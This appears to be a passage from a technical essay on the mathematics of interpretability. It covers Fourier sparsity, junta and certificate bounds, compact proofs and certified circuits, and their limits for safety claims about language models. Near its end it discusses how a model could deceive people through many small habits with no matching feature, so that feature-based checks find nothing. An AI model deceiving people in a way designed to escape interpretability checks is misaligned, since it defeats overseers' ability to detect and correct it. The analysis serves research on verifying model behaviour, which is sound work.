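A bounded range also limits the number of interactions that matter. By Parseval's identity the squared coefficients of a bounded function add up to at most 1, but that alone would allow a trillion coefficients of one millionth each. For low degree, the Bohnenblust–Hille inequality is stronger. With p = 2d/(d + 1), every function of degree d with outputs in [−1, 1] satisfies

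(Σ |c(S)|^p)^(1/p) ≤ B,

where B depends only on d. The exponent p is 1 at degree 1, where the inequality is the bound on absolute values from before, and 4/3 at degree 2. It is always below 2, so small coefficients count for more than they do in Parseval's identity.

To turn this into a list, sort the coefficients by size and keep the N largest. Every dropped coefficient has size at most B/N^(1/p), since otherwise the N kept ones would already break the inequality. The squares of the dropped ones then add up to at most

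(B/N^(1/p))^(2−p) · B^p = B²/N^(1/d).

This error is at most ε once N reaches (B²/ε)ᵈ, however many variables there are. Every bounded function of low degree is therefore approximately sparse. The normalized sum is not, because reaching an error of ε takes nearly all of its n terms.

Bohnenblust and Hille proved the original inequality in 1931, for complex polynomials, to settle a question about infinite series. Until 2026, the best known B for on/off variables grew like exp(c√(d log d)). Ivanisvili (2026) lowered it to a constant times d²⁷ in *Polynomial growth of Bohnenblust-Hille constants on the Hamming cube*. In the same month, Slote, Tseng and Volberg (2026) reduced the exponent to 2.943 in *An $m^{2.943}$ Bohnenblust–Hille Bound on the Boolean Cube*. Both proofs adapt a method that Pellegrino and Teixeira had developed for complex polynomials. They split the variables at random into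 two groups, so that most large interactions include variables from both, and then bound the function's coefficients by those of the functions obtained by fixing one group.

With the new constant, the list has at most (C·d^5.886/ε)ᵈ entries for some constant C. The junta theorem also gives a short list of all sets of up to d variables from the junta, but that list can have 2^O(d²)/ε^(2d) entries, which is far more at high degree. Conversely, the variables on the Bohnenblust–Hille list form a junta, but the bound on its size is weaker than the junta theorem's at high degree.

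Eskenazis and Ivanisvili used the inequality to learn bounded functions of low degree from random examples. Their method estimates every coefficient up to order d from a single set of examples, keeps the estimates above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. The inequality limits both the number of coefficients kept, each with a small error, and the total weight of those dropped. As Ivanisvili notes, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of n. By a standard estimate, about 370,000 random inputs are enough to estimate all single-variable and pair coefficients of 1,000 features to within 0.01, with 99 percent confidence. For 34 million features, it takes about 790,000.

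The degree d has a larger effect on the number of examples needed. If every estimate is accurate to within b, the final error is proportional to b^(2/(d+1)), so halving the error takes 2^(d+1) times as many examples. The method also reduces only the number of network runs. It still has to compute an estimate for each of the 5.8 × 10¹⁴ pairs, which SPEX avoids by choosing its inputs carefully. The examples must be uniformly random settings, with about half the features on, while a sparse autoencoder turns on only a few dozen of its thousands of features.

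For variables with more than two values, *Support-Sensitive Bohnenblust-Hille Inequalities and Local Invariants on Hamming Schemes* (2026) proves a similar inequality and learning result. It limits the number of variables in each term but not their powers, so it suits interactions among variables such as months.

### Logits, probabilities and decisions

Language models produce unbounded, bounded and two-valued outputs. A logit, the raw score that a model computes for each possible next word, has no fixed range. The model converts the logits into probabilities between 0 and 1. Picking the more likely of two answers gives a two-valued decision.

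Suppose the difference s between the logits of two answers is the normalized sum of n features. The probability of the first answer is then 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and the model picks that answer when s is positive. For large n, the logit difference, the probability and the model's choice have quite different Fourier expansions.

| Output | Possible values | Share of variance from single features | Relevant features |
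|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | any number | 100% | n |
| Probability | 0 to 1 | 98.4% | n |
| Decision | two | 63.7% | n |

The logit difference, the probability and the decision all depend equally on every feature, and no function of only a few features approximates any of them well relative to its variance. Restricting the output introduces higher-order interactions. An additive formula describes the logit difference exactly, but it misses 1.6 percent of the variance of the probability and 36 percent of the variance of the decision. If the logits vary more widely, the probability is nearly always close to 0 or 1, and the share of its variance that an additive formula misses rises toward 36 percent.

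Whether a low-order fit limits the number of features therefore depends on which output it describes. Boix-Adsera and Tessler's fits, in which single positions and pairs explained about 97 percent of the variance, were for log-odds. Even a perfect fit of that kind would allow the log-odds to depend on any number of features. Any particular network's logits have some maximum absolute value R, so the theorems for bounded functions apply after dividing by R. But a mean squared error of ε in the logit becomes ε/R² after the division, so the junta theorem allows R⁴ times as many variables, or 160,000 times as many for logits between −20 and 20.

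Probabilities range from 0 to 1, but those of the behaviors that matter most for safety may vary over only a small part of that range. Suppose the probability of a harmful answer varies a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.01. A constant still approximates it with a mean squared error below 0.000025. The junta theorem guarantees a better approximation only when ε is smaller than that error, which makes 1/ε² greater than 1.6 billion. If we could prove that the probability never exceeds 0.01, we could multiply it by 100 and get a much better bound. Without such a proof, the logit is the more informative measurement, although the theorems for bounded functions give weaker guarantees for it.

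The exact theorem applies to decisions, but a decision can have a much higher degree than the score it is based on. In the example above, when the number of features n is odd, the score has degree 1 and the decision has degree n.

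## Few variables on each input, many variables overall

A function can depend on few variables in two senses. On each input, a few variables may be enough to determine the output, even if different inputs need different ones. A function with small junta size meets a stronger condition, because the same few variables determine its output on every input. A two-valued function of low degree needs fairly few variables on each input, but the total number of variables it depends on can still grow exponentially with the degree.

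### The address function

In the address function, k address bits form a binary number that selects one of 2ᵏ data bits as the output. With three address bits and eight data bits, the function has 11 variables, but finding the output requires reading only four: the three address bits and the data bit they select.

The function is the sum of eight products, each a data bit times an AND that equals 1 when the address selects that bit. Each AND of three address bits has eight nonzero Fourier coefficients, all ±1/8. Multiplying it by a data bit adds one variable to every term, and terms with different data bits can't combine. The function therefore has degree 4 and 8 · 8 = 64 nonzero coefficients.

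| Address bits | Variables | Variables read on any input | Degree | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 4 | 4 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,034 | 11 | 11 | 1,048,576 |
| 20 | 1,048,596 | 21 | 21 | 1.1 trillion |

These are the largest numbers of coefficients that a two-valued function of the same degree can have, 4^(d−1).

As shown earlier, no small junta comes close to the function with ten address bits, because each of its 1,024 data bits determines the output on the same small fraction of inputs. The best explanation that uses 100 variables keeps all ten address bits and 90 data bits. It reproduces 8.8 percent of the variance and predicts the output correctly on about 54 percent of inputs, barely better than chance. Reproducing 90 percent of the variance takes 922 data bits.

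### Decision trees and certificates

Reading the address before choosing a data bit is an example of a decision tree, which works like the parity decision trees described earlier except that each step looks up a single variable. A function's decision tree depth D is the number of lookups that the best tree needs on its worst input.

A certificate for an input is a set of variables whose values on that input fix the output, whatever the other variables are. Each input has a smallest certificate size, and the certificate size C of a function is the largest of these over all inputs. For an AND of 1,000 features, one variable is enough whenever some feature is off, but when all the features are on, the smallest certificate contains all 1,000, so C is 1,000.

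The variables that a tree reads on an input form a certificate for it, so C is at most D. C can be smaller because one can choose a certificate after seeing the whole input, while a tree must choose each variable based only on the values it has already read. In majority of three, any two equal votes are a certificate, so C is 2. If the first two votes a tree reads differ, it must also read the third, so D is 3. For the address function, C and D are both k + 1.

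A shallow tree also limits the degree and the number of relevant variables. In a tree of depth D, each endpoint corresponds to an AND of at most D conditions. The function is a weighted sum of these ANDs, so its degree is at most D. The tree looks up a variable in at most 2ᴰ − 1 places, so at most that many variables are relevant, as Wellens notes. A full tree with a different variable in each place reaches this limit, which is 2,047 at depth 11. A function with a shallow tree also has at least one influential variable, such as an address bit, as Blanc and colleagues explain, although the address bits alone give no information about the output.

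### How low degree limits the explanation of each output

Nisan and Szegedy proved that, for every two-valued function of degree d,

d ≤ D ≤ 16d⁸.

Depth and degree are therefore polynomially related, meaning each is at most a constant times a fixed power of the other. Block sensitivity, which appears in the proof by Chiarelli and colleagues, is polynomially related to both.

Nisan and Szegedy strongly suspected that the exponent 8 was too high, and Midrijanis reduced it to 3 in 2004. The argument is short. Pick an interaction of order d and look up all its variables. Whatever their values, this lowers the block sensitivity by at least 1, a fact that Wellens also used to bound junta size. Repeat this with the function that remains. Once the block sensitivity is 0, no change to the remaining variables can reverse the output, so it is known. Each round takes at most d lookups, which gives

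D ≤ d · block sensitivity.

Wellens proved that the block sensitivity is at most √(2/3) · d² + 1, so the depth is at most √(2/3) · d³ + d.

In 2026, the best known upper bound on depth was still cubic in the degree, according to *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (Kothari, Kovacs-Deak and colleagues, 2026). *Exact Quantum Algorithms for Composed Boolean Functions* (2026) relied on a cubic bound that November. The true exponent is at least 2. *Degree vs. Approximate Degree and Quantum Implications of Huang's Sensitivity Theorem* (Aaronson, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) lists functions whose depth is nearly the square of their degree. Its table puts the exponent for block sensitivity against degree between 1.63 and 2.

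The next table compares the limit on lookups with the limit on relevant variables. For degrees 5 and 10, it uses Wellens's separately calculated bounds on block sensitivity, which are tighter than those from the general formula.

| Degree | Most lookups on any input | Most relevant variables |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75 | 80 |
| 10 | 580 | 4,499 |
| 20 | 6,551 | 4.61 million |

At degree 5, the depth bound is barely stronger than the bound on junta size, and at lower degrees it is weaker. At degree 20, a few thousand variables are enough to determine the output on any single input, although millions may be relevant overall.

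An explanation can need more variables than the degree. Nisan and Szegedy give the example

z₁ + z₂ + z₃ − z₁z₂ − z₁z₃ − z₂z₃,

which equals 1 when one or two of the three variables are on and 0 otherwise. Its degree is 2, but when all three are off, turning on any one of them changes the output, so the certificate has to include all three. Replacing each variable with a fresh copy of the function, and doing this repeatedly, multiplies the number of variables by three and the degree by two each time. With 243 variables the degree is only 32, yet the input with everything off still needs all 243.

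*Optimal Unambiguous DNFs and Alon-Saks-Seymour* (Pabbaraju, October 2026) gives a wider gap. Its function is defined by a list of rules, each an AND of a number of conditions proportional to n, and outputs 1 if some rule applies. No input satisfies more than one rule, so the function is the sum of the ANDs, and its degree is at most proportional to n. When a rule applies, its conditions are a certificate. But on some inputs where no rule applies, every certificate contains a number of variables proportional to n², a fixed share of all the variables. Explaining why a behavior didn't occur can therefore take many more features than explaining why it did. Certificate size can grow as the square of the degree, but not much faster than the cube.

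None of this carries over to scores, since even an average of 1,000 variables has no certificate smaller than all 1,000.

### How short certificates limit the total

Short certificates do put some limit on the total number of variables. Wellens proved that if every input of a two-valued function has a certificate of at most C variables, then

number of relevant variables ≤ ½ · 4ᶜ,

where the exponent is the certificate size C.

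The proof resembles the one by Chiarelli and colleagues for degree. For a relevant variable xᵢ, consider the pairs of inputs that differ only in xᵢ and have different outputs. Let m be the largest combined certificate size of any such pair, and give xᵢ the weight 2^(−m). Since m is at most 2C, every relevant variable has weight at least 4^(−C), and it is enough to show that the weights add up to at most ½.

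Now take the smallest certificate that any input has, and suppose that it contains c variables. Every other input needs at least c variables too, so each variable in this certificate has weight at most 4^(−c). Fix these c variables in all 2ᶜ possible ways. On average, the remaining variables lose no weight. One of the settings makes the function constant, which leaves no weight at all, and the others leave functions of lower degree. If the bound of ½ holds for those functions, the total weight of the original is at most

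c · 4^(−c) + (1 − 2^(−c)) · ½.

This is at most ½ because c · 2^(−c) never exceeds ½, so the bound holds at every degree.

For C = 5 the limit is 512 variables, and for C = 10 it is 524,288. The earlier bound, which follows from a theorem Simon proved in 1983, allowed about 10.5 million at C = 10. Wellens's bound is close to the best possible because of a variant called the monotone address function. It outputs 1 if more than half of its address bits are on and 0 if fewer than half are. If exactly half are on, it outputs a data bit, and each possible set of half the address bits has its own data bit.

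| Certificate size | Variables in the address function | Variables in the monotone version | Wellens's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 78 | 512 |
| 10 | 521 | 48,638 | 524,288 |

The monotone version with 48,638 variables has 18 address bits. If nine are on and the selected data bit is 1, those ten variables are a certificate, since turning on any further address bit also gives 1. A decision tree must be able to reach all 48,638 variables, so it needs at least 16 lookups on some input, compared with ten for the certificate. Kothari and colleagues note a limit on this gap: the smallest possible tree depth, D, is at most the product of the certificate sizes for the two outputs. Certificates of ten variables therefore guarantee a tree of depth at most 100.

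For a dictionary of 34 million features, Wellens's bound barely restricts the number of relevant features once C exceeds 12. It allows 33.6 million at C = 13 and more than the dictionary contains at C = 14.

### Explaining one prompt at a time

SPEX and attribution graphs both explain a model's output on a single prompt. Their explanations are usually not certificates, because the parts left out still have some influence. Even if every prompt had an exact certificate of 55 on/off features (the number of nodes in one of the attribution graphs described earlier), Wellens's bound would allow about 6 × 10³² relevant features in total.

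It would be useful to know how many different features appear in the explanations of 100 prompts, then 1,000, then 10,000. The address function with ten address bits shows how this count can grow. After 100 random inputs, the explanations together contain about 105 variables, and after 1,000 inputs about 649. At that point, more than a third of new inputs still need a data bit that no earlier explanation included. Finding nearly all 1,034 variables takes around 10,000 inputs.

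No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured this growth for a language model. The closest is *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026), which extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task. It used six tasks, including addition and science questions, and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Each circuit was the 10 percent of parts with the highest estimated effect on the answer. The parts were attention heads and whole MLP blocks in one version and single neurons in another.

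Li and Subramani then measured how much of a prompt's circuit consists of parts that appear in at least half of the task's circuits. The median was 88.6 percent for heads and blocks but only 3.9 percent for neurons. Removing the few recurring neurons still reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of random ones, so a task's neuron circuits do share a core, although most of each circuit lies outside it.

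These figures imply a minimum size for the union of the 1,000 circuits. In the median case, 96.1 percent of the neurons in a neuron circuit are absent from more than half of the circuits, so there must be at least 1.92 times as many such neurons as one circuit holds. Adding the recurring neurons raises the minimum to 1.96 times the size of a single circuit, or about 20 percent of all the neurons in the MLP blocks. The figures give no upper limit, so the union could include every neuron in those blocks.

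The high figure for heads and blocks doesn't establish that few of them matter overall, because explanations can overlap heavily and still involve many variables in total. In the address function with ten address bits, ten of the eleven variables in every explanation are the same, so 91 percent of each explanation recurs, yet the union contains 1,034 variables. Heads and blocks can't spread out this way simply because each model has only 234 to 1,188 of them. Tasks also share heads and blocks. With one of the two methods for estimating effects, removing another task's circuit reduced accuracy almost as much as removing the task's own.

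Some of the variation among neurons may come from the estimates rather than the model. Only 16 percent of the neurons that either method selected for the same task appeared in both circuits. A union of noisy circuits grows even if the model uses the same neurons every time.

Studies of prompt wording suggest that at least part of the variation is real. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced which earlier parts of a model cause each attention head to attend where it does. In their prompts, one of two named people gives something away, and the model has to name the recipient. Circuits in GPT-2 Small averaged 85 parts and 154 connections. They formed distinct clusters based on the order of the names, while those in Pythia-160M, another small model, clustered by minor changes in wording. When the group translated the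 prompts into other languages, the models reused many of the same parts but often sent different signals between them, so the finer description varied more, as it did with heads and neurons.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) likewise found little overlap between circuits for different wordings of the same task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested whether the differences matter by extracting a circuit from 600 prompts of one variant and using it on another. The circuit often failed there, and for some pairs of variants, neither circuit could explain the model's behavior on the other variant. A curve may therefore level off over a thousand prompts with the same wording, then rise again when the wording changes.

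There is also evidence that circuits for different facts reuse the same parts. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) compared 3,000-part circuits for 200 facts in GPT-2 Large and found that pairs of circuits overlapped far more than random sets of the same size. But overlap between pairs is weak evidence about the size of the union. In the address function with ten address bits, two explanations typically contain twelve variables between them and share ten, far more than random sets would.

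Researchers could estimate the missing curve from circuits they have already extracted. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, is the number of features that appear in exactly one explanation, divided by the number of explanations. This is roughly how many new features the next prompt will add, provided that prompt comes from the same source as the others. For the address function after 1,000 inputs, the estimate would be about 0.38.

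## What each kind of enumeration claim needs

If that estimate falls close to zero, a fixed set of features covers nearly every prompt. Whether this is enough to support a claim about the model depends on the kind of claim. Four kinds are common in interpretability.

| Claim | What it needs | Is an approximation enough? | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No interaction of this kind exists" | a bound on degree, or a provably complete list | only to rule out large interactions | every setting of the chosen variables |
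| "These are all the interactions that drive the output" | low sparsity and readable entries | yes, with the error stated | usually one prompt |
| "We ran every case" | small junta size | only for a claim about most cases | all, if the same variables matter on all of them |
| "This feature plays no part in that behavior" | one irrelevant variable | only for a claim about most cases | all, or those the test samples |

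### Ruling out an interaction

To claim that no combination of features makes a model reveal a password, a researcher has to rule out combinations that nobody has examined. This requires either a bound on how many features can interact, so that a program can check every candidate, or a provably complete list of interactions.

A good approximation rules out only large missing interactions. If a list explains 97 percent of the variance and the variance is 1, the squares of the missing Fourier coefficients add up to 0.03, so none of them can be larger than about 0.17. An AND of twenty features could still be missing, because each of its million or so coefficients is about one millionth.

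For two-valued outputs, the same sum can prove that a list is complete. If the degree is at most 3, every coefficient is a multiple of ¼, so a missing nonzero coefficient would add at least 1/16 to the sum of squares. Since the total is 1, a list whose squares add up to more than 15/16 is complete. The argument needs a lower bound on the size of nonzero coefficients, which follows from a bound on degree or sparsity.

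Explanations of circuits often depend on unstated claims of this kind. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a nonprofit that looks for mathematical explanations of what neural networks do. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives an example from an image classifier, where an early curve-detecting neuron excites a later one. The weights between them explain the later neuron's behavior only if no third neuron cancels the signal. Researchers usually assume that none does, but a proof would have to show it.

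### Explaining the output with a list

A claim to list all the interactions that "drive" the output is easier to support, because "drive" leaves room for small omissions. A careful researcher states how much of the variance the list misses and which expansion it uses. The list must also be short and clear enough to read.

Most such lists cover a single prompt. If each of 1,000 prompts has its own 100 interactions, the combined list could have 100,000 entries. Short lists for single prompts therefore don't imply a short list for the whole network.

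### Running every case

A complete table of cases needs a single small set of variables that determines the output on every input. It isn't enough for each input to have its own small set, as the address function shows.

Researchers can also reduce the number of cases by restricting the inputs. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) does this for a model about the size of GPT-2 Small that has to close a quotation with the right kind of mark. A circuit with three connections gave the correct mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed set. A program also proved that small changes to the circuit's final internal state couldn't alter its choice, and the whole check took 67 seconds.

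To make this possible, Somani had to change the model, including by removing its normalization layers, which rescale the internal state, and replacing an attention head with a short program that selects tokens by their identity and position. The guarantee therefore applies only to the modified model on those 1,280 prompts, and Somani reports a counterexample outside them. For the similar task of matching brackets, small circuits came close to the full model's answers but failed on some new prompts. Reproducing the model's answers exactly took all 144 attention heads.

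### Ruling out one feature

The claim that a feature plays no part in a behavior requires only that its variable have zero influence. There can be any number of other variables, interacting in any way. To test the claim, a researcher can flip the feature in random inputs and check whether the output changes. The number of flips needed doesn't depend on how many features the network has. But like the random tests of circuits described earlier, this test can miss a feature that matters only in rare combinations.

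Exact claims about single features combine easily. If each of 50 features is irrelevant, no combination of them matters, because flipping them one after another never changes the output. But approximate claims weaken when combined. If flipping any one of the 50 changes the output on at most 0.1 percent of inputs, flipping all of them could change it on up to 5 percent.

Proving that something does matter is much easier, since one example is enough. For each of the circuit's three connections, Somani found 640 prompts on which deleting that connection changed the answer.

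But a part can matter in this sense without the behavior depending on what it represents. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example that includes a circuit which, in +1/−1 notation, multiplies three components with values x₂, x₁ and x₁. The output is x₂, because x₁² = 1, so it doesn't depend on x₁. Deleting either copy of x₁ alone changes the output to x₁x₂, so each copy looks essential, but deleting both leaves the output correct.

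### An example with 10,000 features

Suppose a score is a function of 10,000 features. The amount of checking depends on what else we know about it.

| What we know | What remains |
|---|---|
| No interaction involves more than three features | 1.67 × 10¹¹ candidate sets |
| The same, with a complete list of 500 interactions | at most 1,500 relevant features |
| The same order limit, with 40 known relevant features | 10,701 coefficients |
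| 40 known relevant features, no limit on order | 2⁴⁰ cases, about 1.1 trillion |

At a thousand tests per second, testing all the candidate sets would take a little over five years. A complete list of 500 interactions makes this unnecessary, because any feature missing from the list can be ruled out. Each entry mentions at most three features, so at least 8,500 features have no effect on the score. That leaves up to 1,500 features, which is still far too many to run every case. Without the limit on order, the 500 interactions could involve all 10,000 features.

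With 40 relevant features, the limit on order reduces the work from 35 years to 11 seconds. The limit also helps to find those 40 features. At degree 3, as noted earlier, flipping a relevant feature changes even a real-valued score on at least a quarter of all settings. A program can therefore draw 100 random settings and flip each of the 10,000 features in every one. This takes about a million runs, or 17 minutes, and the chance of missing any of the 40 is below one in 70 billion.

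This calculation requires exact arithmetic, because a relevant feature may change the score by less than the rounding error. It also assumes that the other 9,960 features have exactly zero effect, which is unlikely in a trained network.

If the output is a two-valued decision of degree 3 instead of a score, it has at most 12 relevant features and at most 16 interactions. All four kinds of claim are then easy to check, but the degree limit has to hold for the decision itself, not just for the score behind it.

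### From single layers to the whole network

Researchers often study one layer at a time, but all three counts can grow when layers are combined. If a layer's outputs have degree 3 and the next layer has degree 2 in those outputs, the combination has degree at most 6. When the inner functions share no variables, the degrees multiply exactly, as Chiarelli and colleagues explain. Replacing each variable in the outer function's largest interaction with the largest interaction of its inner function gives a product that contains all the variables in those inner interactions, and no other term in the expansion can cancel it.

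A stack of 32 bilinear layers can therefore reach degree 2³², about 4.3 billion, although the degree can't exceed the number of variables. With 10,000 features, the bound rules out nothing once the stack has 14 layers. If each unit has two inputs, the number of variables an output can depend on also doubles with each layer, reaching 1,024 after ten layers.

Sparsity can grow much faster. Suppose the outer function has s terms of order at most d, and each inner function has t terms. Expanding a product of d inner functions gives up to tᵈ terms, so the combination has at most s·tᵈ. For example, if each input to a three-way majority vote is itself a majority vote with t terms, on separate variables, the three single-variable terms become 3t terms and the triple product becomes t³.

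| Layers of votes | Cases for checking each unit | Relevant variables and degree | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 32 | 9 | 76 |
| 3 | 104 | 27 | 439,204 |
| 4 | 320 | 81 | 8.5 × 10¹⁶ |

Someone could read all four interactions of every unit in the four-layer network and still have no readable list of interactions for its output. An additive approximation also gets worse over the layers, explaining three quarters of the variance of one vote but only (¾)⁴, or 32 percent, of the variance of the final outcome.

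Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) faced this growth in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* when they calculated which internal states a small change to an input could produce. They described these states with polynomials, and multiplying a polynomial with h₁ terms by one with h₂ terms can give h₁h₂ terms. They therefore kept the largest terms and replaced the others with a range of possible values. Keeping 16 terms was enough for nearly exact results, though the ranges somewhat weaken the final guarantee.

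Guarantees for individual layers have to be compatible before they can be combined into one for the whole model. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which researchers use as readable substitutes for parts of a model. For each layer of GPT-2, they proved a limit on how far the substitute can differ from the original over a region of internal states. To extend this to the whole model, they would have to show that each layer's possible outputs stay inside the region checked for the next layer. At layer 6, the region was about five times too small. Enlarging it would weaken the limit there and could require larger regions in later layers.

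Irrelevance carries over to later layers without any such growth. If a feature affects none of the values that a layer passes on, it can't affect anything that depends only on those values. In a weight-sparse transformer, if no path of nonzero weights connects the feature to the output, the feature is irrelevant on every input, and we can show this without running the model. Normalization counts as a connection, since rescaling the internal state lets each part affect the others. This proof will rarely work in dense models, because nearly every pair of features has some weight between them.

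### Proofs based on an explanation

Understanding how a network works can make it unnecessary to run it on every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how much work this saves. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are only 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so they could run them all to get each network's exact accuracy.

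These networks have a single attention head, which favors larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. Raising a number by one makes it receive about 3.4 times as much attention. The researchers used this explanation to construct proofs that guarantee a minimum accuracy with much less computation. One proof shows that if a network is right on certain inputs with at most three distinct numbers, it must also be right on a related input with four. Like a bound on order, this lets small cases settle larger ones. Shorter proofs avoid going through all the triples by grouping small numbers and assuming the worst case for each group.

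| Method | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three distinct numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Avoid going through triples | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The proof based on three distinct numbers needs about four million times fewer operations than running every input, and its guarantee is only slightly weaker. But it guarantees only average accuracy. At 95.3 percent, almost 790,000 answers could be wrong, and the proof doesn't identify which ones, so it can't rule out a rare dangerous case.

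The guarantees get weaker because a proof must allow for the worst case of whatever the explanation leaves out. When Gross and colleagues separately simplified the matrices that determine attention, each simplification introduced only a small error. But the worst possible combination of these errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee became useless. They suspect errors will build up in this way across the layers of larger networks.

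In AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), Gross described interpretability as compressing explanations of large models. On this view, running every input is the longest explanation. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) similarly criticizes earlier work for trying every input to a network, because this isn't feasible for larger inputs and doesn't compress anything.

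Compact proofs are now also used to test whether an explanation is right. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) examined networks trained on group operations, a generalization of addition. Its explanation gave good guarantees for a large fraction of the networks, and many of the others turned out to work differently. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this test because it rewards both accuracy and simplicity.

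ARC funded the work by Gross and colleagues but considers proofs unworkable for large networks, because a proof must cover every possible interaction between a network's parts. ARC is developing estimates that assume the parts don't interact in any special way unless someone points out that they do. For the networks that find the largest number, such an estimate came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did.

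ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains how this could help with rare events. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate the probability of all three occurring together. Someone who knows the conditions are independent can estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results. The product would be badly wrong if the conditions had an unnoticed common cause.

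*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to networks with random weights. Its method calculates how the neurons in each layer vary together, up to a chosen order, without running any inputs. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method was more accurate than random sampling for the same amount of computation, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger for rarer events. It handles depth less well than sampling does, and the theoretical guarantee applies only to random weights. Such a method could show that a behavior is extremely rare, but not that it never occurs.

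### Proofs for inputs near an example

Another approach keeps the worst-case guarantee but limits it to inputs close to known examples. Hadad and colleagues searched for circuits in small image classifiers and required them to match the full network throughout a region around each image. When the search checked the match only on sample inputs, 9.5 to 46.5 percent of the circuits met this requirement, depending on the dataset. When a program had to prove the match before removing each part, all of the circuits met it and were only slightly larger. The proofs took 3 to 50 minutes per circuit, while the sample-based search took less than a second.

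They also tested whether the parts outside a circuit matter. Circuits found by setting those parts to zero or to their averages still matched the network only 33 to 63 percent of the time when those parts could take any values that occur in the region.

Zhang and colleagues applied the idea to two attention heads in GPT-2 Small that earlier researchers had found to detect repeated names. They could prove that one head's most-attended token stayed the same under tiny changes to the input on all 60 test prompts, but could prove this for the other head on only one prompt. Two heads with the same label can therefore differ greatly in reliability. The guarantee doesn't cover replacing even a single word, because changes several times larger than these are still only 3 to 7 percent of the distance to the nearest different token.

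Ladner and Althoff considered replacing words with synonyms. They could guarantee for only two or three of the 20 most active features on a sentence that the feature stays among the 20 most active. This instability comes partly from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next word for 21 percent of the sentences after a single synonym replacement.

According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), compact proofs and certified circuits still work only on small models. Covering only some regions of inputs is a more basic limitation for safety. Elhage and colleagues warned that features describing only a narrow range of inputs won't be enough, because safety claims have to hold for all inputs, including ones unlike the training data.

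### Behavior without a matching feature

All four kinds of claim start from a list of variables. Critics of using feature lists to establish safety object that a network may do things that correspond to no feature on the list. A complete list would fully describe the network only if the strong feature hypothesis were true, meaning that the network represents everything it uses as separate features, each with a meaning that a person can understand. Researchers have found many understandable features, but that doesn't show that networks use nothing else.

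The philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation helps explain the objection. A chess program may choose a move after searching thousands of positions. It behaves as if it knew why the move is good, but no variable inside it represents the reason. Similarly, an AI system could pursue a goal through many separate habits without having a feature for the goal. A search for a "deception" feature would then find nothing, even though the model deceives people.

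It is also unclear when a list is complete. A network that represents three colors and three shapes needs only six features, but a larger dictionary may contain all nine combinations, such as "red square". At the extreme, a dictionary could have an entry for every text in its training data. Some variables, such as a counter of how often a step has been repeated, may also have no meaning outside the computation that uses them. Researchers who interpret features by looking at the texts that activate them could easily misunderstand such a variable.

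Researchers can still use features to find problems, because finding one dangerous feature is informative even if the list is incomplete. The objection applies to conclusions drawn from not finding one.

Elhage and colleagues' suggestion to make claims about circuits answers part of the objection. It allows a model to have features for deception as long as they don't affect, for example, the circuit that determines what it tells a user. But this assumes the model has such features. If it misleads people through many small habits instead, the claim about the circuit can be true while the model is still deceptive.

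A better reply is to define the behavior by what the model does and to use the features only as coordinates. Let f measure how misleading an answer is. If the features fully describe the internal state, f is a function of them, even if no single feature means "deception". A researcher can check, without knowing what the features mean, whether any three of them together raise f. Tacit behavior would appear as interactions between features or as the sum of many small effects.

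This reply depends on a reliable way to measure deception, which may be harder to get than the list of features, and on features that leave out nothing important. Ladner and Althoff point out that a substitute network can closely match the original and still lack a feature for something unsafe. They suggest treating a persistently large difference between the two as a sign that the substitute has too few features.

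How well the reply works also depends on the kind of tacit behavior. A goal that a model pursues through thousands of small habits might have a nearly additive effect on f. Checking low-order interactions could then reveal the goal, but it would involve far too many features to run every case. A decision from a long search, like the chess program's, probably involves high-order interactions among many features, so both methods would likely miss it.
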